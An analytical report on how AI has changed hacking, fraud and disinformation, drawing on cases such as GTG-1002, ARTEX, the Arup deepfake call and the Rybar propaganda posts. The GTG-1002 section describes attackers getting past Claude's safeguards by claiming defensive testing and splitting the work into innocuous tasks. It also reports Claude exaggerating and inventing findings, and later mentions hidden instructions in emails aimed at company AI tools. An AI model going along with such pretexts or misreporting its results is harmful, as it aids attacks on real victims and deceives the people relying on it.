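GTG-1002 connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to standard, mostly free hacking tools and ran several copies of it at once. A person chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit one and reported its findings to a person, who decided whether to go ahead. People also decided whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to take.

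Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The attackers got around the training by claiming the operation was defensive testing and splitting it into tasks that each looked harmless.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but doesn't explain what it counted. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting the contents of a database, and the human spent 5 to 20 minutes. The human's share of the time was at most about 14% in either case, which fits the estimate. But the humans made the most important decisions, so their share would be much larger if measured by decisions instead of time.

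Claude also hindered the attackers by often exaggerating what it had found and sometimes making things up, such as reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because someone has to check the results. The obstacle may not be large, since trying a password takes seconds and a group with 30 targets can tolerate some false leads.

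Outsiders can check very little of this account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would let other companies search their own records for the same intruders. It also didn't explain how it had linked the group to the Chinese state. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, describes the group slightly more cautiously, as having a "likely China nexus". MITRE's entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

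Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, because it sells AI to defenders and used the report to recommend AI for defence. It would gain little, though, from inventing a case in which spies used its product to break into government agencies. The basic account is credible, but the attribution to China and the 80% to 90% figure depend on Anthropic's own claims.

### 832 banned accounts

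GTG-1002 was exceptional. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, written for Anthropic by Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), gives a broader picture of how attackers use Claude. They analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched a summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, producing 13,873 observations.

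Most of these people used Claude for programming. It helped 560 of them, or 67%, to develop malware, and about 65% to disguise files or code. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to others inside a network. In April 2026, just after the study period ended, Claude Mythos Preview completed a whole simulated attack, including that stage, so models could soon do far more than attackers had been asking of them.

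The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Phishing became less common, while tasks that suggest an attacker is already inside a network, such as looking up its user accounts, became more common.

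The rise in risk scores is hard to interpret. An account can score highly without a known victim, so the score measures how worrying the activity looked rather than whether an attack worked. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also selected only the 832 banned accounts they had enough detail about, and someone who does more with the model probably leaves more detail. They conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a rising share of high scores in a selected sample can't show that.

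An attacker's technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 and used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. According to the researchers, the group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another without waiting for instructions. If so, one skilled programmer could make such software and give it to many unskilled attackers.

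A company's own data also leaves out anyone who uses another company's model. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid monitoring, and concludes that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers do. That seems right, but the data may exaggerate how much AI helps an ordinary criminal, because someone who gave up after Claude refused to help would have left Anthropic very little to analyse.

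### What criminals told each other

People who gave up are more likely to appear in a study by researchers at the universities of Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde. They searched CrimeBB, a database of more than 100 million posts from underground cybercrime forums, for discussions of AI from November 2022 onwards, when ChatGPT came out. They used machine learning and also examined samples by hand.

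The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* found that most cybercriminals lacked the skills or resources to do anything new with AI. Coding assistants mainly helped people who were already skilled. Criminals had more success using AI to hide patterns that defenders look for, and to run social media bots for harassment and fraud. Safeguards on the main chatbots were reducing harm, although some forum members had begun to find ways to manipulate the chatbots.

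This is partly because cybercrime was already easy to get into. Most of it relies on automated tools and ready-made materials, so a criminal who can get malware from someone else has little reason to learn to make it with a chatbot.

This is compatible with Anthropic's findings, because the two studies looked at different people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 criminals tried AI and 1% of them found it useful. The forums would be full of disappointed users, but there would still be 1,000 successful ones, more than the 832 in Anthropic's sample. The forum study is also likely to miss some successful users, because a criminal with a profitable new method has good reason not to describe it to competitors, and hackers who work for a government are unlikely to discuss their operations there.

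The university gives no end date for the posts, but the study had already passed peer review and was due to be presented at a workshop in June 2026, so it can't cover that autumn's attacks. Those attacks make the study a weaker guide to the present, though they don't undermine its description of the first years after ChatGPT. If most criminals depend on tools that other people make, they can use AI without mastering it once someone builds it into a tool they can download, which happened in July 2026.

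### A warning in June and a tool in July

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned about frontier models. They said assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). The warning was a forecast and included no count of attacks.

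Mishcon de Reya cites Verizon's annual report on data breaches, in which attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier. AI may have contributed, but the figure doesn't distinguish attacks that used it from those that didn't.

ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to test an organisation's defences, appeared in July. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (Khandelwal, 2026) explains that the user sets a goal, and the program works out the steps and can attack many targets at once. Anyone could download ARTEX, whereas GTG-1002 had to build a similar tool itself.

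Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks. On 8 October it disappeared from GitHub, a code-sharing site, after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. A count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers, but the count still shows that taking down a free program achieves little once people have copied it.

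Two security investigations in October linked ARTEX to groups in China. Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, which it considers aligned with the Chinese state, had used the tool in an attack that exploited ConnectWise, a company whose software other businesses use to manage their computers. The group's AI agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 customers. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

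The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to Vapor Panda, a group based in China. It targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malware at nine. That is a success rate of less than 5%, but access to nine organisations might still be valuable to a spy agency.

### Japan's breach reports

Japan has published some of the clearest figures on what happened next. Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives the number of reports of unauthorised access to personal data that Japan's privacy regulator received each month:

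| Month in 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in the first half of October was about five times September's. Reports since April totalled 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The previous year's average was about 105 a month, and reports were already well above that in April, three months before ARTEX came out. The tool therefore can't explain the earlier increase, though it may explain part of October's.

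The figures have other weaknesses. Businesses must report possible leaks as well as confirmed ones, and the table counts reports by the month the regulator received them, which may not be the month of the attack. A contractor and the company whose data it handles may both report the same incident, so a break-in at a supplier with 50 clients could produce 51 reports. The figures also leave out finance and telecommunications. Because of these duplicates and omissions, the true number of incidents could be higher or lower.

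Headlines focused on a total of 260 million people whose data may have leaked, about twice Japan's population. The total includes many people more than once because they were affected by several incidents. Six of the incidents each involved more than 10 million people.

The regulator's table doesn't mention AI. The link to AI comes instead from Japan's National Cybersecurity Office. In late October, the office said attackers might have used AI to research and break into targets, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). By 5 November it considered this highly likely, according to 日本時事新聞's *攻撃にAI使用の可能性高い 政府が事業者に注意喚起、低リスクの弱点も組み合わせ侵入か* (2026). Two days later, *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, described many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools".

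The office may well be right that attackers are highly likely to be using AI, but it doesn't estimate how often, and its judgement would be true whether they used it in 5% of the incidents or 95%. The surge in reports is well established, and AI is a plausible cause of much of it, but these figures don't show how many of the 830 reports involved AI.

### The NCSC in November

Martin reported that when the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise as much as discoveries of new software flaws. Three weeks later, the agency said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

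These statements seem to conflict but may be about different things. The earlier one compared exploitation with the flaws that AI was helping software makers find, while the later one was about familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection between two programs. The agency may also have needed several weeks to collect and investigate the autumn's incidents.

The NCSC warned of a "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks but gave no number, so the increase could be a third or tenfold. It said some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*. The AI agents used common security tools and gave attackers no technical ability they couldn't have had before, but the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and adapted at once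 when something failed.

Martin reports that they were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. The autumn's reports probably capture noisy attacks much better than quiet ones, because investigators will readily notice a crude AI agent that tries everything in quick succession but may never learn that a careful spy used AI to plan an intrusion.

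### The FBI in December

In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, the FBI warned of campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. The FBI now calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order from the Trump administration, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Despite the title, the attackers were using existing AI tools, and humans still directed them.

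The FBI named no victims, gave no number of incidents and announced no arrests. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said the same week that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. Khandelwal notes that CISA didn't separate attempted break-ins from successful ones. The American warnings therefore confirm that these attacks are happening but give almost no information about the damage.

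The FBI says the signs of an AI-run attack include very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly discovered passwords. ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in the traffic it sends. The name is fairly strong evidence that ARTEX was used, but an attacker can remove it. Speed is weaker evidence because ordinary automated programs are fast too. Investigators could therefore miss some AI-run attacks and mistake some conventional attacks for AI-run ones.

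The advice suggests that the attacks succeed by combining minor faults. An AI agent can link several small configuration errors to gain an administrator's powers, and the headline of the Japanese report of 7 November raises a similar possibility. A company that fixes its most serious flaws first may leave such a route open for months. The FBI recommends giving priority to any fault on a path to an important system, even if it looks minor on its own, and using software to automatically disable stolen passwords and isolate infected machines.

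It also warns that attackers can hide instructions in an email or invoice to trick a company's own AI tools. The cybercrime forum study had argued that poorly secured AI systems at ordinary companies were a more pressing danger than criminals' use of AI. That argument has held up better than the study's message of "don't panic yet".

### What states gained and what criminals gained

The best-documented gains have gone to states, or at least to groups linked to them. In 2025, GTG-1002 used AI to attack about 30 targets with little human effort. A year later, Storm-0940 tried to break into the systems of thousands of organisations. These groups mainly gained speed and scale rather than new kinds of attack. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on the security company's own casework, similarly concludes that AI helps attackers and defenders move faster through familiar operations, with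 only limited evidence of entirely new types of attack.

Speed and scale are very useful to an intelligence agency, which mostly wants documents and, unlike a criminal, doesn't have to turn its access into money. Someone has to read those documents, but attackers were already using Claude in 2025 to sort stolen data by its intelligence value. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to add little for strong states, but they gave too little weight to how many more targets the same number of people could attack with it.

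All three groups have links to China, so they provide little evidence of what Russia, Iran or North Korea have gained. Attribution can also be disputed. American officials increasingly suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX in recent attacks on US government systems, according to a New York Times report cited in InternetUA's *ФБР* (2026), but Beijing rejects the accusation.

Criminals have also gained from AI, though it is harder to say how much. The FBI reported that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX. The 832 banned accounts show strong demand for help with malware, but Anthropic's analysis doesn't separate criminals from states. For a criminal with little skill, the most useful change is probably a free program that will search hundreds of organisations for an old weakness. None of these reports describes a criminal group's use of AI in as much detail as Microsoft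 and CrowdStrike describe its use by the Chinese groups.

That difference may exist partly because large security companies follow state groups for years, name them and publish reports on them, while a small manufacturer that loses its data to an unknown criminal may never find out how it happened. Criminals may therefore account for most of the autumn's AI-assisted attacks, even though nearly all the detailed cases are about spies.

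## How does AI change fraud?

Many fraudsters don't need to break into a computer network, as the hackers and spies in these cases did, because they can persuade the victim to send the money. British banks call this authorised push payment fraud, and it cost their customers £576.4 million in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the industry's trade association. Persuading someone takes research, writing, conversation and sometimes acting, and AI can now help with all of them.

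### What AI does in a scam

Kong (2025) links rising losses from technology crime in Hong Kong to criminals using AI to identify high-value targets. In the first seven months of 2025, these losses rose 18% on a year earlier, to HK$3.6 billion, although the number of cases fell slightly. The average loss rose from about HK$158,000 to HK$189,000, but a few very large thefts could also have caused this. Losses from hacking alone rose more than elevenfold even though there were fewer cases, which suggests that such thefts are at least part of the explanation.

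The fraudster then has to write to the victim and keep the conversation going. A language model can write fluently in languages the fraudster doesn't speak, and produce thousands of conversations that all look different. This is especially useful for romance scams, in which British victims made an average of 9.7 payments each, usually starting with small ones. But many of the largest gangs already had cheap labour. Organised criminals in Southeast Asia run much of the world's cryptocurrency investment fraud, and they force trafficked people to chat with victims. AI probably helps such a gang less than it helps a lone fraudster who couldn't otherwise talk to 50 people at once.

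AI can also produce deepfakes, which are audio, images or video that pass for a real person or event. In a "distress" scam, a cloned voice imitates a relative who urgently needs money. Fake videos of celebrities or chief executives advertise investments that don't exist.

Fraudsters can also use a fake face to pass an identity check. In August 2023 Hong Kong police arrested nine people suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans, in a case involving HK$200,000. The US Department of Justice alleges that defendants at a company's American subsidiary kept a departed employee on the payroll for almost five years and took his salary. When human resources asked for a video call with him, they allegedly used face-swapping to make an impostor look like him.

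### The video call in Hong Kong

In mid-January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a London-based engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. It told him to carry out a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2024) reports that he was suspicious at first, but put his doubts aside after a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Over about a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million). Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that the money was gone by the time police were alerted on 29 January.

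According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, police believed the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public clips of the executive they were impersonating. The employee and the fraudsters never interacted during the meeting, which made the deception simpler than a live conversation with deepfakes. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent their remaining instructions by instant message.

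The video therefore only had to convince people who watched it without asking questions. According to The Standard, Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the Hong Kong police, said that fraudsters pose as bosses because subordinates generally don't interrupt their bosses. They also claim to be very busy and leave straight after giving instructions, so nobody has time to ask for an explanation.

Security against hackers would have made no difference. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, points out in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud* that nobody compromised the firm's systems, and calls the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering". The employee had good reason to doubt the message, but the call that reassured him came from the people who had sent it. Evidently nobody reached the real chief financial officer by another route in time. If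 the 15 transfers were of equal size, a phone call to London after the first would have saved about HK$187 million.

Many companies have a call-back rule for this reason. Before making an unusual payment, staff must ring the person who asked for it, using a number the company already holds. The rule works however good the fake is. Hong Kong police also suggest asking a caller to turn their head or answer a question that checks their identity. Either request would have exposed a recording, but a live face-swapping program may cope with a head turn, and a well-informed fraudster may be able to answer the question.

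Since then, Hong Kong has concentrated on the bank accounts that receive stolen money. Another government answer, *LCQ9* of October 2025, reports 4,906 arrests for fraud and money laundering in the first eight months of that year. About 70% of those arrested held "stooge accounts", the local term for money mules' accounts. A law due to take effect that November would let banks share information about suspicious personal accounts, as ten banks already did for company accounts. These measures give banks a better chance of freezing the money before the fraudsters move it on, though they can't reveal that a face is fake.

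Telephone scam reports averaged 615 a month over those eight months, down from 767 in 2024 but still far above the 268 in 2023. Total deception cases rose 4.3% in the first half of 2025, so some fraudsters may have changed their methods.

### A chief executive and then a lawyer

In February 2026, two years after the Arup case, fraudsters deceived Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. Posing as Intesa's chief executive, they asked for money over WhatsApp. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reports that they also used AI to recreate the voice of a well-known business lawyer. According to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026), Fideuram's chairman believed the request and told his finance department to arrange the transfers. About €95 million went abroad, and €36 million was still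 missing in September. A call-back rule would have helped only if it also applied to the chairman.

American prosecutors describe the same combination of a fake chief executive and a fake lawyer. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports charges against three people accused of taking about $129 million from companies by using deepfake voices and video to impersonate executives and lawyers. The alleged losses listed in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) include nearly $5 million from a hospital system in Missouri and about $11.5 million from a British technology company. No court has convicted any of the three on these charges, and lawyers for one deny them.

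Heaton, a technology adviser, argues that the fakes didn't need to be perfect, because the companies let a convincing voice authorise a payment. The supposed lawyer was there to stop anyone checking with the supposed chief executive. Con artists could play both parts long before AI, but they would have struggled to sound like someone the victim knew.

### What the FBI counts

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public, began recording which complaints mentioned AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives these losses:

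| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support scams | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment scams | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
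| All crimes | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The FBI's "business email compromise" category covers scams in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers to redirect a company's payments, and would include a case like Arup's. AI-related complaints made up only 1% of the losses in this category, despite the attention that deepfakes of executives get. Losses in distress scams, which use cloned voices, came to just over $5 million.

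The true figures for AI could be much higher. A victim may notice that a video looks odd, but can't tell whether a person or a model wrote six months of affectionate messages. The FBI says the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment fraud proves that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, but the gap would look the same if most of the fraudsters had used no AI. Victims certainly miss some uses of AI, but nobody knows how many.

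Even a perfect count of scams that used AI wouldn't measure uplift, because some victims would have lost their money without AI. A randomised trial could test whether AI-written messages are more persuasive than human-written ones, but AI can help fraudsters even if its messages are no more persuasive, because they are so cheap to produce.

Most police forces have even less data, because they classify crimes by what the offender did rather than the tools used. Hong Kong police recorded 2,143 blackmail cases between January 2025 and May 2026. *LCQ11*, the government's answer to a legislator in July 2026, says the police don't count how many involved AI because it is only a means of committing the offence. Other estimates can differ widely from police records. A legislator who asked about deepfakes in 2024 mentioned a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong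 Kong in a year, while the police had recorded three cases since the start of 2023.

### Impersonation falls in Britain

UK Finance divides authorised payment fraud by the story the criminal tells, but it doesn't count fraud involving AI separately. If deepfakes were driving up losses, the biggest increases should be in scams that depend on impersonating someone.

| Type of scam | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
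|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as a chief executive | £12.7m | £11.9m | £5.6m | −53% |
| Posing as police or bank staff | £137.3m | £67.9m | £55.5m | −18% |
| False invoice or account details | £56.7m | £43.1m | £41.3m | −4% |
| Investment | £171.7m | £158.1m | £221.5m | +40% |
| Goods that never arrive | £64.1m | £98.7m | £118.1m | +20% |
| Advance fee | £32.1m | £35.3m | £58.4m | +65% |
| Romance | £30.9m | £31.8m | £39.2m | +23% |
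| All, including other impersonation | £583.2m | £484.0m | £576.4m | +19% |

Losses fell in each of the first three categories. The figure for criminals posing as chief executives is erratic because it covers only 197 cases, and one theft the size of Arup's, about £20 million, would have more than quadrupled it. But the number of these cases also fell, from 461 in 2021. Scams by criminals posing as police or bank staff fell even further, from 29,406 cases to 6,016, while voice cloning became cheap and easy.

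Defences also improved, so cloned voices may be helping fraudsters even though losses fell. UK Finance credits publicity campaigns and warnings shown while a customer is making a payment. Banks also check whether the name the customer typed matches the account, which can expose a criminal who claims to be the customer's solicitor or supplier.

Those checks are much weaker against investment fraud, because the customer intends to pay that account. The name matches, and a customer who trusts the investment will probably ignore a warning. Delaying the payment by a day may save someone who has panicked after a call from a fake policeman, but it does little for someone who has believed in an investment for three months, unless the bank uses the day to talk to them. The first payments are also often small, so the bank's software has nothing unusual to detect.

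Fraudsters may therefore have moved from impersonation to investment scams because banks made impersonation harder, which they could have done without AI. Since October 2024, banks have also had to refund most victims of authorised fraud, so banks have more reason to stop fraudulent payments and victims have more reason to report them. The consumer group Which? (2026) notes that fraud rose sharply in transfers within the same bank and transfers abroad, which the refund rules don't cover. It attributes the rise to increasingly sophisticated "AI-driven scams", but the rise could also have come from fraudsters looking for the least protected payments.

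### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Losses reported to the FBI rose 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out. Annual growth then slowed to 21%, 33% and 26% over the next three years. In Britain, authorised payment fraud cost slightly less in 2025 than in 2021, even before allowing for inflation. Investment fraud there fell in 2023, the first full year in which criminals could use ChatGPT, then doubled over the next two years. AI may have contributed to that increase, but some of the losses recorded in 2025 come from scams that began years earlier.

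In the United States, losses reported to the FBI rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. AI would account for about a fifth of that rise if none of the $893 million in AI-related losses would have happened without AI, and if there had been no such losses the year before. Both assumptions overstate AI's effect, but the $893 million understates it by leaving out losses where the victim didn't notice AI. A fifth is therefore a reasonable guess, though a tenth or a third would fit the evidence about as well.

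AI may have increased fraud attempts more than losses. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection technology, say that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose 62% in 2025. Confirmed cases of authorised fraud across the industry rose only 7%. These figures would fit if AI made scams easier to attempt and banks stopped most of the extra ones, though better detection would also raise the count of attempts.

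All these annual figures end in December 2025, before the Fideuram fraud and the past year's improvements in AI. The FBI's next report should allow the first year-on-year comparison of AI-related losses. By then more victims will suspect AI, so more complaints will probably mention it even if fraudsters use it no more than before.

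## How does AI change disinformation?

Disinformation is false or misleading material spread to deceive. Governments and hired firms often spread it through influence operations, which are campaigns that hide who runs them and may mix false claims with true ones. Someone who wants to swing an election usually has to influence many people, whereas a fraudster can make a living from a lie that one person in a thousand believes.

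AI could make disinformation cheaper to produce, more persuasive or more widely seen. One of these doesn't guarantee the others, because a campaign can publish many more posts without reaching or persuading more people.

### Cheaper production

AI has clearly made propaganda easier to write. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who produced seven tweets with one prompt. Six of them appeared on X under different accounts. Other users had ChatGPT translate articles from Russian into Argentinian Spanish, or write commentary that African news sites published under the name of an academic who probably doesn't exist. Some asked for text without em-dashes, to hide that a model had written it.

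A model can write posts for almost nothing, but writing is only part of the cost of an influence operation. A model can't supply local agents or stop platforms from closing accounts. The same report covers a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. According to the user's documents, 300 people in one province were working on influence operations. ChatGPT refused to help this user plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it. The user said social media companies closed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. A proposal for Rybar's most ambitious project in Africa had an annual budget of up to $600,000, and Rybar's plans included local agents and large events.

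### More persuasive arguments

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 AI models. The model argued for a position on one of 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. They moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's position than a control group did. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points.

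Conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which is a common fear about AI, added less than one point. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked much better. Extra training made a small open-weight model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so a propagandist wouldn't necessarily need a leading company's model.

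People's choice of candidate seems harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested models that argued for a candidate in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, with more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

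*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses, but the models still shifted people's views 4.6 points further. The models also beat professional fundraisers at getting participants to give real money to charity.

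#### Accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, the more persuasive setups were also less accurate. On average, 16.0% of the models' claims were inaccurate, but in the most persuasive setups 29.7% were. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

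The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the 2026 experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely whether or not they were accurate, but this compares 13 group averages, and individuals would vary much more.

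Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. So a propagandist may gain little from lying in itself, but can fill a conversation with false claims and lose almost no credibility.

#### Outside the experiment

Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

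The conversations were also unusual. Participants were volunteers in online surveys, and in the 2026 study they typically talked for 14 minutes. Few people would discuss transport policy with a stranger's chatbot for that long. If a campaign held such conversations with 1% of a country's voters and moved each by 12.9 points, the national average would move by 0.13 points, of which about 0.02 would remain ten months later. A campaign that targeted voters in a few marginal districts would do better, but it would first have to find them and get them to talk.

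A covert campaign has a further problem, because accounts that pretend to be people must write at human length and speed or reveal that they are automated. The models in the 2026 study wrote nearly 300 words per reply in under a second, and when the researchers held them to human limits, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The campaign could still argue as well as a champion debater in thousands of conversations at once, which no government could afford to hire people to do.

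### Wider reach

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. The table covers seven cases from 2026, taken from OpenAI's February report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank* and CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

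| Operation | Reported | Evidence of reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | February | Articles on regional news sites; a few hundred followers per Facebook page | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian commentary in Africa | February | Articles on news sites; about 3,000 followers on one Facebook page | Low 4 |
| Posts for Russia's Rybar network | February | From 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch | High 3 |
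| Chinese posts on US data centres and tariffs | June | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| Russia-linked fake think tank | August | Few views per post; 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers on related Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Iranian fake journalists | October | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; few reactions | 4 |
| Russian-run think tank in Latin America | October | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

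The scale doesn't count readers. An article on a small news site is rated 4 even if hardly anyone opens it, while a tweet with 150,000 views stays at 3 if no news outlet picks it up. The ratings also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

One prompt produced all six Rybar tweets, which makes them a rare natural experiment. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed came from one with 827. Six tweets can't prove much, but an account's existing audience seems to have mattered far more than the text.

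Operators without an audience can reach one by placing false stories in established media. OpenAI found that in the October cases such stories reached more people than fake accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The Iranian operation, which looked like the work of a firm for hire, invented at least seven journalists and offered articles under their names to small and medium-sized outlets.

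The Russian operation, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, ran a think tank called the Social Research Center under an invented director, Mia Clark. Its Latin American employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operation released fake audio of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. In another fake recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians.

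CyberScoop calls the two October cases the first high-impact operations OpenAI has reported, but the company had already rated two others a low 4 in February, so only the rating of 5 is new. It is hard to credit AI with most of that success, because the unwitting staff wrote most of the think tank's material and the Russians seem to have used ChatGPT mainly for reports to their superiors. The fake recordings are AI's clearest contribution.

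OpenAI's data, like Anthropic's on hackers, leaves out anyone who uses another company's model. Some of the evidence comes from operators' reports to their bosses, who presumably want to hear that the work is succeeding. OpenAI also has an interest in some of what it reports, since it needs data centres and its June report is about covert Chinese criticism of them. It does call the underlying debate legitimate and admit that the posts had almost no effect.

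An operation that aims to silence someone can do harm without a large audience. The Chinese user described filing thousands of complaints against a dissident, Hui Bo, to get X to restrict his account, and creating dozens of fake accounts that imitated it. OpenAI couldn't confirm how this was done, but by November 2025 X had restricted the account and searches showed the imitations.

#### Swarms

Most of these operations relied on people to prompt the model and run the accounts. EU DisinfoLab's *From botnets to AI swarms* discusses a possible next step, in which AI agents run many accounts together. Each account would keep a consistent personality, and the agents would test which messages get a response and adapt. They could aim to make a fringe opinion look common, which might influence people who would never listen to an argument for it.

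Such a swarm would be harder to detect than a traditional botnet, whose accounts all post the same text. But this is a forecast, not a measurement of what swarms have done. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report had asked for code to automate logins and manage accounts on several platforms, which is a step towards running a swarm. Their posts still got little or no response, and a swarm of new accounts would also start with no followers.

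### After an attack

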